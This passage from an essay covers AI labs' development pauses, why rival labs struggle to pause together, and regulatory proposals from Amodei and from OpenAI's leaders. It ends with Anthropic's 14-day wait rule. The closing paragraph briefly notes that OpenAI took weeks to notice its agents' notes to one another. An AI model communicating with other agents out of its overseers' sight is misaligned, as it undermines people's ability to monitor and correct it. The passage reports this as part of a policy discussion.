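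The pauses also did not show that rivals could stop together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at an August briefing of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI later said that its September pause had set it back against competitors. A company that falls behind whenever it pauses alone has a reason to keep its pauses short, even if every company would prefer a longer pause that applied to all of them.

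Amodei therefore wants a US federal law. He proposes mandatory risk assessments before training and before release, independent tests, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as his essay. They want limits on how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control over their future, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

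These proposals would also affect who could compete with the companies making them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. That is a reasonable concern about who writes the rules, but it doesn't settle whether companies can slow down together without rules.

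Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This bears directly on Gans's argument because the rule relies on people, not the AI's own reluctance, to hold the work back. Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days may not be long enough to discover what a new model is doing, since OpenAI took weeks to notice its agents' notes to one another.
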